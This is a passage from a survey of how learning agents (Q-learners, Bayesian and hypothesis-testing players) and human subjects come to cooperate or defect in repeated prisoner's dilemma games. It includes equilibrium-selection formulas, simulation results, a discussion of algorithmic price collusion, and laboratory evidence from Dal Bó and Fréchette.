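Meylahn and Schäfer measure the strength of an equilibrium by the smallest gap, across situations, between the values of the better and the worse action. The learner's estimates of these two values are most likely to reverse order where the gap is smallest. The gap is like a deviation loss, except that the player takes the wrong action only once and then returns to its best play. Every gap contains the factor 1 − δ, which the figures below omit because it does not affect comparisons.

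Under mutual ALLD, a player's action has no effect on what the other does later, so the gap is the same in all four situations:

(1 − ε/2)(P − S) + (ε/2)(T − R).

Under mutual WSLS, the gap in value between the prescribed action and the alternative is smallest after mutual cooperation or mutual defection, when both players should cooperate. Without exploration, this gap equals δ(R − P) − (T − R). A player who defects gains T − R immediately but loses R − P in the next round, when both players defect instead of cooperating.

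Setting the two gaps equal, with exploration included, gives the discount factor above which WSLS is stronger than ALLD:

δc = 2(T + P − R − S) / ((1 − ε)[2(R − P) + ε(P + S − R − T)]).

The following values are for T = 1, R = 0.8, P = 0.1 and S = 0.

| ε | WSLS is an equilibrium above | WSLS is stronger than ALLD above |
|---|---|---|
| close to 0 | δ = 0.29 | δ = 0.43 |
| 0.1 | δ = 0.35 | δ = 0.54 |
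| 0.2 | δ = 0.45 | δ = 0.71 |

Exploration weakens WSLS because it makes the next round depend less on what a player does now. At δ = 0.65, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2 reduces the gap for WSLS from 0.16 to 0.09, while the gap for ALLD stays at about 0.11. The formula therefore predicts mostly cooperation at ε = 0.1 and mostly defection at ε = 0.2.

In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, δc is 1 even without exploration, so ALLD is stronger than WSLS at every δ. With the same payoffs, TFT was stronger than ALLD for any δ above 1/2, but this doesn't help Q-learners cooperate because TFT is not an equilibrium for them.

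GRIM is weaker than ALLD by the same measure. After a defection, a GRIM player should defect, as an ALLD player would. But cooperating has a small chance of restoring mutual cooperation, because the other player might explore in the same round. At δ = 0.65 and ε = 0.1, this chance cuts the gap from 0.105 to 0.053. Above δ = 0.80, the player does better by cooperating, so GRIM is no longer an equilibrium. Geng and colleagues also find that GRIM becomes unstable when δ is large and exploration is rare.

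The boundary is a heuristic. How long learners stay at an equilibrium depends on the size of the random fluctuations in their estimates and on the gap those fluctuations must overcome. Meylahn and Schäfer compare only the gaps, on the grounds that the exploration rate is the same everywhere, although they note that the fluctuations also depend on payoffs. They also compare only two equilibria directly, whereas the tree method would include every route through the other strategy pairs.

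### How well the boundary predicts behaviour

Meylahn and Schäfer tested the boundary in simulations with 13,680 parameter settings. They fixed T at 1 and S at 0, and varied R, P, δ, α and ε. For each setting, they ran ten simulations of 200 million rounds each from different starting estimates. One run started with all estimates at the highest payoff and one with all at the lowest. Three started at the values for ALLD, GRIM and WSLS, and five started at random values.

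They tracked the three equilibria and two other strategy pairs, mutual ALLC and a pair of "anti-GRIM" players, who cooperate only after mutual defection. Together, the five pairs took up 90% of the time on average when α and ε were both 0.1, and 77% when both were 0.2. GRIM hardly ever appeared. Mutual ALLC appeared mainly when R was close to T, even though it is not an equilibrium. Learners sometimes reach ALLC because it can be a best reply to other strategies, including GRIM, and they gain little by leaving mutual ALLC when R is close to T.

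Meylahn and Schäfer scored the predictions with the macro F1 score, which is the average of the F1 scores for the two predicted outcomes. Each F1 score combines the share of predictions of that outcome that were right with the share of actual cases that the boundary identified. The macro score is 1 for perfect prediction and at most 0.5 for a rule that always predicts the same outcome. The result depends on how cooperation is defined.

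| When a setting counts as cooperative | Macro F1 score |
|---|---|
| ALLC, WSLS and anti-GRIM take up more than half the time spent at the five pairs | 0.85 to 0.95 |
| Mutual defection occurs in less than half of all rounds | About 0.95 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs in at least half of all rounds | 0.6 to 0.7 |
| Mutual cooperation occurs at least half as often as between two WSLS players | 0.7 to 0.9 |

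The first definition is generous, because two anti-GRIM players alternate between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. The third is strict for learners who explore this much. Two WSLS players both cooperate in 82% of rounds at ε = 0.1 but in only 67% at ε = 0.2, where learners would need to use WSLS about three quarters of the time to reach 50% mutual cooperation through WSLS alone. Near the boundary and on its cooperative side, learners also spend considerable time in rounds where only one of them defects, and each is the defector equally often. The boundary is therefore a good guide to when mutual defection stops dominating, but a much weaker guide to when mutual cooperation takes over.

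Moving the boundary in any direction lowered the score, so the boundary didn't succeed merely because the cases were easy. It was less accurate at high δ, where the observed border between cooperation and defection curves away from the formula's straight line for R and P.

### What is proved and what the step size does

Meylahn and Schäfer's proof that there is a unique recurrent set relies on exploration, which gives each player a probability of at least ε/2 of taking any given action. So a player always has some chance of acting for many rounds as if it were following a particular fixed strategy, whatever its estimates are. If this lasts long enough and α is small enough, the other player can learn the best reply to that strategy. Both players can learn in this way at once, so the recurrent set includes every pair in which each strategy is a best reply to some strategy.

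The convergence of the occupation times remains a conjecture. Meylahn and Schäfer outline a proof that requires a smoothness condition, roughly that learners with slightly different estimates have nearly the same chances of reaching any later set of estimates. They could not establish whether this condition holds, but they suggest that adding random noise to the payoffs would probably make the process ergodic.

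The proof also gives an explicit upper limit on the step size α. This limit is below 0.0004 for every value of δ in the main simulations, but the simulated learners use steps of at least 0.1. The theorem might still hold for larger steps, but the evidence for the simulated learners comes from the simulations.

Meylahn and Schäfer checked for convergence by comparing the ten runs for each setting. They treated a setting as stationary if every tracked pair's occupation time differed by less than five percentage points between any two runs. In a preliminary search with α and ε between 0.01 and 0.20, settings with both a small step size α and a low exploration rate ε failed this test. The exploration rate needed to pass was roughly proportional to δ/α, so halving the step size roughly doubled it. At δ = 0.85, many runs that seemed close to agreement were still switching between long stays at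 different pairs.

The main simulations therefore used only α and ε of at least 0.1 and δ of at most 0.85. Even within these limits, three combinations with low α and ε were close to failing at high δ. Outside this range, the boundary's score fell to 0.85 with α and ε both at 0.05, and to 0.82 with both at 0.025.

The boundary does not depend on the step size because the step size does not affect the values of the actions. The step size determines how far each observation moves an estimate, and so how many unlucky rounds it takes to reverse the order of two estimates. Smaller steps lengthen visits to both WSLS and ALLD, which greatly increases the time needed to reach the long-run shares but does not change the formula's comparison of the two gaps.

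In *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Schaefer (2022) found that the step size α affects where cooperation begins. Schaefer simulated Q-learners with one round of memory and values of α and the exploration rate ε between 0.01 and 0.1, and predicted cooperation from a population model of GRIM against ALLD, using the ratio of how strongly the two outcomes attract the population. The ratio at which cooperative strategies appeared was proportional to ε and to δ/(1 − δ), with a further factor that Schaefer estimated separately for each α.

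These games lasted only a million rounds in the main simulations, and learners with low starting estimates cooperated less than those with high ones. The effect of α may therefore partly reflect runs that were still affected by their starting estimates. In the cooperative pairs, mainly, both learners played WSLS, both played ALLC, or the pair alternated between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Schaefer also compared the Q-learners with people in laboratory versions of the repeated game, and found correlations above 0.8 between their cooperation rates.

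### Learners without memory

A Q-learner that ignores the previous round has only two estimates, one for cooperating and one for defecting. It can't reward or punish the other player, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. In *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion*, Xu and Zhao study such learners in a class of games that includes the prisoner's dilemma and price competition. Without exploration, the learners can get stuck at mutual cooperation because each one's estimate for defecting is too low for it to try defecting. With a small constant exploration rate, a series of experiments by one player at a time can move them away from cooperation. Once they defect and have accurate estimates, only simultaneous experiments by both can move them away from defection. Mutual defection is therefore the only stochastically stable outcome.

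The learners can take extremely long to reach the equilibrium. Suppose a player's highest estimate for any action is 0.8, and it tries the other action and earns nothing. The update still moves that action's estimate towards δ × 0.8, where δ is the discount factor. This is 0.72 at δ = 0.9 and 0.40 at δ = 0.5. Experimenting with bad actions can therefore make them look almost as good as the best one. Play moves towards and away from the equilibrium like a random walk, and the time to reach it grows faster than exponentially with δ. In price competition, the learners converged within a manageable time if at least one of them never experimented with unprofitable prices.

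The step size α affects the time to convergence in a more complicated way than it does for learners with memory. With smaller steps, the estimates take more experiments to reach their equilibrium values, but misleading experiments do less harm. At high δ, raising α from a very low level first shortens the time to convergence, then lengthens it and finally shortens it again.

Averaging over random events can hide the eventual collapse of cooperation. Geng and colleagues calculate the average path of Q-learners in a one-shot donation game. They find a resting point at which both actions have equal estimates and the players cooperate more often than they defect, as long as ε is below 1 − √(c/b), which is 42% when b = 3 and c = 1. They attribute this cooperation to insufficient exploration, since defecting still has the higher payoff. Xu and Zhao explain why a similar result from an earlier model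 often fails in simulations. On the average path, two players who start with the same estimates stay identical. In a single run, small differences between them build up until one exploits the other, and both end up defecting.

The form of exploration can reverse the long-run outcome. In *Reinforcement learning in a prisoner's dilemma*, Dolgopolov (2024) also studies memoryless learners as they stop experimenting, and derives a formula for whether they learn to cooperate or defect, given the step size and the payoffs. According to Xu and Zhao, mutual cooperation can be stochastically stable in Dolgopolov's model under a logit rule, where players try an action less often the worse they rate it. Cooperators with a very low estimate for defection then almost never test it. Each test moves the estimate only a fraction α of the way to the true value, so the step size affects how unlikely they are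 to stop cooperating.

### Fluctuations, exploration and patience

Random fluctuations can also help learners with memory reach cooperation. Barfuss and Meylahn found that, for Q-learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the fluctuations caused by learning from limited experience doubled the final rate of cooperation, to as much as 80%. A high δ, a low exploration rate and a small step size helped too.

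Geng and colleagues vary these fluctuations by having learners update their estimates with the average of a batch of experiences. The random part of each update shrinks with the square root of the batch size. In a stag hunt where all players share the same estimates, the rate of switching between mutual defection and mutual cooperation falls exponentially as batches get larger. If exploration is rare and cooperation is risk-dominant, the learners leave defection sooner than cooperation, so they spend more time cooperating. Larger fluctuations make learners who start at defection leave it sooner, but learners cooperate more than they defect in the long run only if cooperation is the harder equilibrium to leave.

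In the same paper, learners choose among reactive strategies instead of single actions. Starting from a random mixture, the population moved through ALLD and TFT to GTFT. It then cycled among GTFT, ALLC and a strategy that does the opposite of TFT, while cooperation stayed close to 100%. These learners know each strategy's long-run payoff against the current population, whereas a Q-learner has to discover those payoffs through its own play.

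More exploration favours defection in Meylahn and Schäfer's formula, but not under every learning rule or in every game. In Geng, Chen and colleagues' *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (2026), learners adjust their probabilities of cooperating and get a bonus for keeping their choices varied. Any defection moves the game into a bad state where nobody earns anything, and the game has only a 5% chance of recovering each round. With b = 5, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, a small bonus leaves cooperation and defection both stable, each attracting about half of all starting points. A moderate bonus removes the stable state of defection, so the learners end up mostly cooperating from any mixed starting point. A large bonus makes their choices too random to sustain much cooperation.

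The bonus has this effect because it weakens a strong preference for defection, and occasional cooperation then prolongs the good state. These calculations follow the average path of learning, which shows where learners settle from each starting point. Meylahn and Schäfer's boundary instead concerns how learners divide their time between two equilibria that both remain available.

### The dispute over algorithmic collusion

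Economists who study pricing programs treat a high price as cooperation between firms and a price cut as defection. Meylahn and Schäfer recount that Calvano and colleagues found in 2020 that Q-learning programs could keep prices above the competitive level. The programs also appeared to punish price cuts and then return to high prices, which looks like the reward and punishment that sustain cooperation in repeated games. This behavior would concern regulators because the programs do not communicate or follow instructions to collude.

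Critics argue that the high prices may be a by-product of how the programs learn. In many simulations, the exploration rate declines towards zero. If two programs both have high prices when this happens, they may keep them because neither tests a lower price often enough to learn that it is more profitable. Abada and Lambin identify this decline as a main cause of the cooperative patterns, and argue that the apparent punishments may also be artefacts of learning.

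For programs without memory, Xu and Zhao's results support the critics about the long run. High prices disappear if the programs keep exploring uniformly at a low rate. They also disappear without exploration if the programs update their estimates for every price by calculating what that price would have earned against the competitor's actual price. But customers could pay too much for a very long time before two ordinary Q-learners reach the competitive price.

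In Meylahn and Schäfer's simulations, learners with one round of memory never stop testing the alternative action, yet they spend most of their time at cooperative strategies in a large range of settings. This counters the argument about declining exploration for such programs. The round of mutual defection that follows a defection under WSLS is also a real punishment. Above the equilibrium threshold, following WSLS is each player's best reply to the other, so this cooperation doesn't depend on the learners failing to notice a profitable defection.

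It is less clear how well these results apply to actual markets. The learners choose between two actions instead of many prices, and they act at random in 10% to 20% of rounds, which could be expensive for a firm. If two programs set prices once a minute, a run of 200 million rounds would take about 380 years. Over any realistic period, the programs' starting estimates could matter more than the long-run shares.

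Firms also choose which programs to use. Meylahn and Schäfer say their result does not yet amount to algorithmic collusion, because it remains to be shown that firms have an incentive to use such learners and are likely to do so. *Learned Collusion* (2023) addresses part of this question by letting players choose a bias in how their program turns estimates into actions, such as a tendency to favour cooperation. The biases that are stable when both players adjust them strongly promote cooperation for a wide range of payoffs, whatever the programs' initial estimates. Cooperation persists in that model because each player benefits from using a biased program. This explanation differs from both insufficient exploration and the relative strength of WSLS.

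## Learning by testing hypotheses about the other player

Some learners, unlike Q-learners, model the other player separately. They form a view of the other player's whole repeated-game strategy, including responses to defections that have not happened yet, and choose a reply to it. Theorists first studied Bayesian learners, who assign probabilities to the other player's possible strategies and update them after every round. Learners who hold one hypothesis and test it from time to time are less sophisticated, but they come close to equilibrium under weaker conditions. Which equilibria they favour depends on how they replace a hypothesis.

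### Bayesian players and the grain of truth

Suppose each of two players thinks the other uses either GRIM or ALLD, with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9. A player's best reply is GRIM if they believe the other uses it with probability above 5.6%, the same tipping point as for TFT. If both players initially put this probability at 10%, both use GRIM. Each sees the other cooperate in the first round, which rules out ALLD, and they keep cooperating. If both initially put it at 3%, both defect, and each becomes certain that the other uses ALLD. In both cases, the players end up predicting each other correctly and playing an equilibrium, but their initial beliefs determine which one.

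Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved a general version of this result in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*. It requires each player's beliefs to contain a grain of truth, meaning that they give positive probability to the strategy the other player has actually chosen. The players then learn to predict future play, and their own play comes to resemble an approximate equilibrium. Levy (2014) showed in *Limits to Rational Learning* that the players' actions may still stay far from the play of every exact equilibrium.

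A grain of truth is hard to guarantee, because each player's strategy depends on beliefs that the other cannot see. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2005) gives an example with two actions, H and T. Each player is certain that the other chooses H with some fixed probability in every round, and tries to learn that probability. With suitable initial beliefs, this is fictitious play. Both players are wrong, because both respond to past play.

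Nachbar proved that the problem is general. In a large class of games, no beliefs meet all three of these conditions: players can learn to predict any strategy they consider possible, each player has a best reply that the other considers possible, and the strategies they consider possible are varied enough not to build in coordination from the start.

In the proof, each strategy has an "evil twin". In the earlier fictitious-play example, where players earn something only if their actions differ, the twin of a player who always chooses A is another player who always chooses A. If the first player learned to predict the twin, always choosing A would no longer be a best reply.

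Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, replies that such a twin also harms itself. Two players who choose best replies would stop matching once they could predict it, so they don't need to be able to learn this pattern. If players only have to learn optimal play, Bayesian learning becomes possible in many coordination games, but matching pennies, where one player wins what the other loses, remains a problem. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, also found very simple games in which players with incomplete information almost never learn to predict each other, even approximately.

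The prisoner's dilemma falls outside Nachbar's theorem because defection is the better action in every round. This doesn't help cooperation, because a player who is sure that the other ignores the past always defects, and always defecting (ALLD) is itself a strategy that ignores the past. Two such players predict each other correctly and never cooperate.

### Populations whose members die

The belief that opponents ignore one's past can also be true. Suppose each role in a game has a large population of players. In every round, players meet randomly chosen opponents, and each player then dies with probability 1 − γ and is replaced by one without experience. With γ = 0.99, players live for 100 rounds on average, and about 10% have played fewer than ten rounds.

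There is always at least one distribution of experience across the populations that another round leaves unchanged. At such a distribution, members face the same mix of opponents every round, so even those using fictitious play eventually learn the best reply. As γ approaches 1, most members live long enough to learn it, and these distributions approach Nash equilibria of the one-shot game. In the prisoner's dilemma, members therefore learn to defect, because no future opponent will reward or punish them.

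It remains an open question whether populations move towards these distributions from other starting points, whether every Nash equilibrium corresponds to one, and whether stronger solution concepts have matching dynamic properties. Boone and Mertikopoulos's theorem provides such a match for strict equilibria under regularised learning, but it doesn't cover this process.

### Hold, test and replace

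Two players who meet repeatedly need another solution to the grain-of-truth problem, which is that a Bayesian player who gives the true strategy zero probability can never correct the mistake. In Foster and Young's *Learning, Hypothesis Testing, and Nash Equilibrium* (2003), players can correct it because they sometimes abandon a hypothesis and start again. Norman (2006), in *Learning to Forgive*, describes the procedure as follows.

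1. Each player holds one hypothesis about the other's strategy, which may depend on the last m rounds. In the prisoner's dilemma, a hypothesis consists of 4 to the power m probabilities of cooperating, so four for m = 1 and 64 for m = 3.
2. The player uses a nearly best reply to the hypothesis, and takes every action with at least a small probability.
3. In each round without a test in progress, the player starts one with probability 1/s, then records the next s rounds.
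4. If the record differs too much from the hypothesis, the player draws a new one at random. Every region of possible hypotheses has some chance of selection. Otherwise the player keeps the old one.

A single hypothesis can also express uncertainty about the other player's strategy. Believing that the other player uses GRIM with probability 10% and ALLD otherwise leads to the same predictions as believing that they use one strategy that cooperates in the first round with probability 10%, then continues as GRIM if it cooperated and as ALLD if it did not.

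Occasional mistakes let players test predictions about situations that would otherwise never arise. Suppose two players keep defecting and player 1 believes that player 2 uses ALLD. If player 2 uses TFT instead, player 1 can find out only by cooperating and seeing player 2 cooperate in the next round. If player 1 cooperates by mistake in 1% of rounds, a test of 100 rounds contains about one such response, which could also be a mistake by an ALLD player. A test of 100,000 rounds contains about a thousand. The theorems require powerful tests, meaning that the probability of rejecting a correct hypothesis or keeping a wrong one falls exponentially with the length of the test.

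With suitable parameters, Foster and Young's players use an approximate equilibrium of the repeated game nearly all the time. For example, if payoffs lie between 0 and 1, the parameters can ensure that, at least 99% of the time, neither player could gain more than 0.01 by deviating. For long stretches, the strategies are also close to subgame perfect. The players need no prior knowledge of each other's strategies or payoffs.

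In *Regret testing*, Foster and Young (2006) attribute the success of such procedures to inertia and random search. Inertia keeps each player's behaviour steady long enough for the other to learn about it, and random search prevents the players from chasing each other in a cycle. Neither player can tell when they have found an equilibrium, since neither knows the other's payoffs. Under the simpler rule in that paper, players provably take much less time to come near an equilibrium than to leave it.

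The search can still take a very long time. If a player draws the four probabilities of a memory-one hypothesis uniformly, all four fall within 0.1 of their WSLS values once in 10,000 attempts on average. Two players who draw at the same time both succeed once in 100 million attempts. With two rounds of memory, a hypothesis has sixteen probabilities, and a single player's chance falls to one in 10¹⁶.

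The theorem also does not determine how players divide their time among equilibria. Mutual ALLD and mutual WSLS can both be equilibria, so the result is compatible with almost no cooperation and with almost complete cooperation. Norman points out that the probability of the next step can depend on the entire history, so the share of time spent at each equilibrium cannot be calculated from a simple Markov chain.

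### Why forgiving equilibria last

Norman gets a sharper prediction by assuming that players are conservative, meaning that after a failed test they nearly always adopt a hypothesis close to the old one. Norman also lets players choose any nearly best reply to a new hypothesis, whereas Foster and Young's players always respond to a given hypothesis in the same way.

Suppose two players use GRIM with b = 3 and c = 1, and one defects by mistake. Both then keep defecting and earn nothing. Their hypotheses about each other are correct, but eventually one of player 1's tests fails by chance. Player 1 might then adopt a nearby hypothesis under which player 2 has a small probability of switching to WSLS (which Norman calls "perfect tit-for-tat") in a particular future round. Player 1 can try WSLS from that round on, and return to GRIM after a certain number of unanswered attempts to cooperate.

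Player 1 risks little, because player 2 is already defecting and has no harsher punishment. Each unanswered attempt lowers player 1's average payoff by at most c(1 − δ), which is 0.1 at δ = 0.9 and 0.001 at δ = 0.999. If a reply counts as nearly best when its payoff is within 0.05 of the best reply's, player 1 can't make even one attempt at δ = 0.9 but can make fifty at δ = 0.999.

Lasting cooperation requires player 2 to reject a correct hypothesis as well, and to adopt the matching hypothesis about the same round. Further failed tests can then lead both players to put more weight on WSLS and to tolerate more defections before giving up, until each is almost certain that the other uses WSLS. This depends on a series of unlikely coincidences. Even when they all occur, the two players need about two million rounds of testing if each revision can shift only about 1% of the weight and each test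 lasts 10,000 rounds.

Mutual WSLS is harder to leave. After a mistake, the players soon return to cooperation, so they never reach a point where both would gain by switching to another equilibrium. Player 1 may suspect that player 2 would tolerate defection, and so defect. But player 2 has no reason to tolerate it, so the attempt fails and player 1 goes back to WSLS or another forgiving strategy. Moving to an unforgiving equilibrium takes either a large change of hypothesis or several unlikely test failures. A given pair of forgiving strategies may not be stable, but players rarely leave the set of such pairs.

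Norman defines a forgiving state as one in which the players' expected payoffs remain approximately efficient even after the worst series of mistakes, unless that series is very improbable. Payoffs are efficient here if no other equilibrium would make both players better off. Norman proves that two sufficiently patient and conservative players with powerful tests and long enough memories spend nearly all their time in such states. Norman also proves that their strategies are close to subgame perfect, but this result is likely to require more patient players.

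The argument resembles Fudenberg and Maskin's case for efficiency in evolving populations, in which mutants recognise each other by a secret signal. Norman's players keep making mistakes, so they cannot rely on a single signal and must build cooperation gradually.

The proof works only if players are so conservative that large changes of hypothesis are much rarer than the whole chain of coincidences that leads from GRIM to WSLS. Smaller steps make this chain longer and less likely, so large changes must then be rarer still. The theorem is therefore more convincing as an account of which equilibria are fragile than as a prediction of what two players would do in a realistic amount of time.

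An efficient outcome can also include rounds without mutual cooperation. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, the players could alternate between mutual cooperation and rounds in which only player 1 defects. Player 1 would average 2.5 and player 2 would average 1, the least player 2 could accept. Mutual cooperation can therefore occur in anywhere from about half of all rounds to nearly all of them.

### How experimentation divides the payoff

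Jindani (2022), in *Learning efficient equilibria in repeated games*, proposes a rule that also determines how two players divide the gains from cooperation. The players test hypotheses as before, but sometimes drop one even though it has passed. This happens with probability

ε^f(v),

where v is the player's average payoff during the test, ε is a small number and f is an increasing function. Players who earn less therefore experiment more. Jindani does not assume conservatism, and a new hypothesis can lie anywhere.

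With b = 3, c = 1, f(v) = v and ε = 0.0001, two GRIM players are unlikely to both keep playing GRIM under this rule. If each player slips in 1% of rounds, two GRIM players have an average payoff of about 0.03 per round, and each drops its hypothesis 76% of the time after the hypothesis passes a test. Two WSLS players average 1.94, and each drops a hypothesis that has passed less than once in 50 million tests.

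The longest-lasting efficient outcome is the one where f₁(v₁) = f₂(v₂), because both players are then equally likely to experiment. At any other efficient outcome, the player with the lower value of f experiments far more often when ε is small. Raising that player's payoff makes the outcome last longer, until the two values are equal.

In a 2024 presentation of the model, Jindani gives an example in which mutual cooperation pays each player 2 and mutual defection pays 0. If only player 1 defects, player 1 gets 5 and player 2 gets −1. If only player 2 defects, player 2 gets 3 and player 1 gets −1. With f(v) = v for both players, the rule selects payoffs of 2 each, which is the maxmin bargaining solution because it makes the lower of the two payoffs as high as possible.

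The result changes if each player judges a payoff relative to the most they could get without pushing the other's payoff below zero. This maximum is 4 for player 1 and 8/3 for player 2. The table gives each player's probability of experimenting after a test at two possible outcomes.

| Average payoffs | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 2 | ε^0.5 | ε^0.75 |
| 2.4 and 1.6 | ε^0.6 | ε^0.6 |

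The rule now selects payoffs of 2.4 for player 1 and 1.6 for player 2, which give each player 60% of their maximum. This is the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution. The players can reach it if player 1 defects alone in two of every fifteen rounds and both cooperate in the rest.

Learning strongly favors the second outcome over the first only when experiments are extremely rare. Stays at the second outcome last only about 40% longer than stays at the first when ε = 10⁻⁴, but about eight times as long when ε = 10⁻¹².

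Players who experiment more readily can get a larger share. In the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, suppose f₁(v) = v and f₂(v) = v/2. The two functions are equal at payoffs of about 1.14 for player 1 and 2.29 for player 2. At these payoffs, player 2 defects while player 1 cooperates in two of every seven rounds, even though the game is symmetric.

Jindani proves that two players spend nearly all their time close to a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the selected payoffs. The theorem requires an efficient outcome at which f₁(v₁) = f₂(v₂), and some games have no such outcome. Players must have long memories and be very patient, and mistakes and experiments must be rare. Tests must then be long enough that false rejections are rarer than experiments. For the two WSLS players above, a test that tolerates a difference of five percentage points needs roughly 300 observations of each situation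 to keep false rejections below one in 100 million. Some situations arise in only 1% of rounds, so each test takes about 30,000 rounds, or three weeks at one round per minute.

Jindani's result depends on players experimenting less often as their payoffs rise, just as players in Bergin and Lipman's example experimented less at the equilibrium where their payoffs were higher.

### When the least satisfied player decides

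Yang and Wu (2025), in *Learning with Episodic Hypothesis Testing in General Games*, apply a similar rule to finite games with any number of players. Players hold hypotheses about how often the others choose each action in a one-shot game, so a hypothesis doesn't describe responses to past play. The set of possible hypotheses is finite, which makes the process a Markov chain with a unique stationary distribution.

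A player whose hypothesis has passed a test may still replace it, but is less likely to do so when their expected payoff is higher. Once one player does this, the resulting mismatch can lead all players to reject their hypotheses, and the process can then reach any other approximate equilibrium without another rare event. Long-run selection therefore depends on how rarely players leave each equilibrium, which depends mainly on the player with the lowest expected payoff. Yang and Wu use the tree method to prove that, if experimentation depends on payoffs in the same way for all players, the stochastically stable states are the approximate equilibria with the highest minimum payoff.

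In their stag hunt, two players get 4 each from hunting stag together. Hunting hare pays 3 whatever the other player does, and hunting stag alone pays nothing. A player loses 1 by leaving the stag equilibrium and 3 by leaving the hare equilibrium, so hare is risk-dominant. Their rule selects stag because the minimum payoff across players is 4 in the stag equilibrium and 3 in the hare equilibrium.

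Differences in how players experiment can favour one of them here too. In another example, two players earn 2 and 1 if both choose opera, and 1 and 2 if both choose football. Both outcomes are stochastically stable when the players are equally inclined to experiment at the same payoff. If player 2 becomes slightly more inclined to experiment, only football, which player 2 prefers, remains stochastically stable.

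In the choice between TFT and ALLD, the rule selects mutual TFT whenever it is a strict equilibrium, because both players earn more there. With b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.4, for example, it selects mutual TFT, whereas highly sensitive players under introspection dynamics spend nearly all their time at mutual ALLD, which has the larger deviation loss. Deviation losses don't affect the selection in Yang and Wu's model, because a player who experiments may adopt any hypothesis, however much the resulting choice lowers their payoff. In this application, each observation in a test would be a complete repeated game, so a test with 10,000 observations would require 10,000 repeated games.

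## What experiments with people show

Learning models disagree most about repeated games in which cooperation is an equilibrium but defection has the larger deviation loss. Economists have paid people to play these games many times, and most of the players learned to defect.

### How the experiments work

Laboratory games can't go on forever, so experimenters end each one at random. After every round, a computer continues the game with probability δ and otherwise ends it. The players know δ but not which round will be the last. When a game ends, the computer pairs each player with someone else in the room for a new repeated game with the same payoffs and δ. Players therefore gain experience with the game without getting to know one partner.

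*The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2011) reports 18 such sessions with 266 students at New York University. Each student played between 23 and 77 repeated games in just under an hour. In each round, a player earned R points if both players cooperated, 25 if both defected, 50 for defecting against a cooperator and 12 for cooperating against a defector. R was 32, 40 or 48 and δ was 1/2 or 3/4, with three sessions for each of the six combinations.

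Dal Bó and Fréchette measured how risky cooperation was by the size of ALLD's basin of attraction. This size equals the tipping point between GRIM and ALLD, which is the loss from deviating at mutual ALLD divided by the sum of that loss and the loss from deviating at mutual GRIM.

When δ = 3/4 and R = 40, a player who uses GRIM against ALLD loses 13 points in the first round and nothing afterwards. The first round has a weight of 1/4, so the average loss is 3.25. A player who uses ALLD against GRIM gets 50 once and 25 from then on. This averages 31.25 instead of 40, a loss of 8.75. The size of the basin is the first loss divided by the sum of the two, which is 3.25/12, or 27%. It is below 50% whenever cooperation is risk-dominant, and 100% when cooperation is not an equilibrium.

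The table shows how often players cooperated in the first round of a game. Later rounds are harder to compare because players' choices in them depend on what happened in earlier rounds.

| δ | R | Loss from leaving cooperation | Loss from leaving ALLD | ALLD's basin | Cooperation in the first game | Cooperation in all games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 32 | −5.5 | 6.5 | 100% | 34% | 10% |
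| 1/2 | 40 | 2.5 | 6.5 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 10.5 | 6.5 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 0.75 | 3.25 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 8.75 | 3.25 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 3/4 | 48 | 16.75 | 3.25 | 16% | 57% | 85% |

### Equilibrium is not enough

Cooperation was an equilibrium in five of the six treatments, but it grew with experience in only some of them. Dal Bó and Fréchette compared games that began in the first ten rounds of a session with those that began in rounds 111 to 120. Cooperation fell from 29% to 6% where it was not an equilibrium, and from 31% to 22% where it was an equilibrium but not risk-dominant. It rose from 47% to 71% where it was both an equilibrium and risk-dominant.

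Risk dominance also fails as an all-or-nothing rule, which would predict no cooperation in the second group and full cooperation in the third. In three of the nine sessions where cooperation was risk-dominant, players cooperated less in the last game than in the first. Average cooperation over all games in these treatments ranged from 39% to 85%.

The size of the basin accounts for much of this variation, and for more of it than the distance between δ and the equilibrium threshold does. With R = 48 and δ = 1/2, δ is 0.42 above the threshold, and with R = 40 and δ = 3/4 it is only 0.35 above, but players cooperated more in the second case, where ALLD has the smaller basin. When Dal Bó and Fréchette used the size of the basin to explain choices in the last game, adding whether cooperation was an equilibrium or risk-dominant made no significant difference.

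Ranking the six treatments by basin size puts one pair in the wrong order. Players cooperated more at a basin of 81% than at one of 72%, though they had played fewer games at 81% and so had less time to learn to defect. Ranking them by the difference between the two deviation losses, which determines the long-run odds under introspection dynamics, puts all six in the right order, but six treatments are too few to choose between the two measures.

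*On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Dal Bó and Fréchette, 2016) surveys a larger set of data and reaches similar conclusions. It combines data from 15 papers, covering 32 treatments, 2,415 people and about 157,000 choices. In the first game, 54% of players cooperated in the opening round where cooperation was risk-dominant, and 36% did where it was not. By the fifteenth game, the figures were 63% and 20%.

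In treatments where cooperation was risk-dominant (ALLD's basin of attraction was smaller than 50%), cooperation in the fifteenth game rose gradually as the basin shrank, by about 11 percentage points for every ten-point reduction. In treatments where the basin was larger than 50%, cooperation was low and the size of the basin had no clear effect by that game.

Two treatments with δ = 0.875 show how much the sucker's payoff matters. With payoffs rescaled so that mutual cooperation gives 1 and mutual defection gives 0, a player who defected against a cooperator got 1.33 in the first treatment and 1.5 in the second. The cooperator got −0.33 in the first and −3.5 in the second. Cooperation was risk-dominant in both, but ALLD's basin was 5% in the first and 35% in the second. In the seventh game, 86% of players cooperated in the first treatment and about a third in the second.

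### Experience makes the difference

People hardly respond to δ until they have played a few games. In estimates from Dal Bó and Fréchette's survey, raising δ from 0.105 to 0.895 in a fairly mild dilemma increases cooperation by about 13 percentage points in the first game, 39 in the seventh and 61 in the fifteenth. Early experiments, in which people played only one repeated game per treatment, found small effects of δ, and inexperience is a likely reason.

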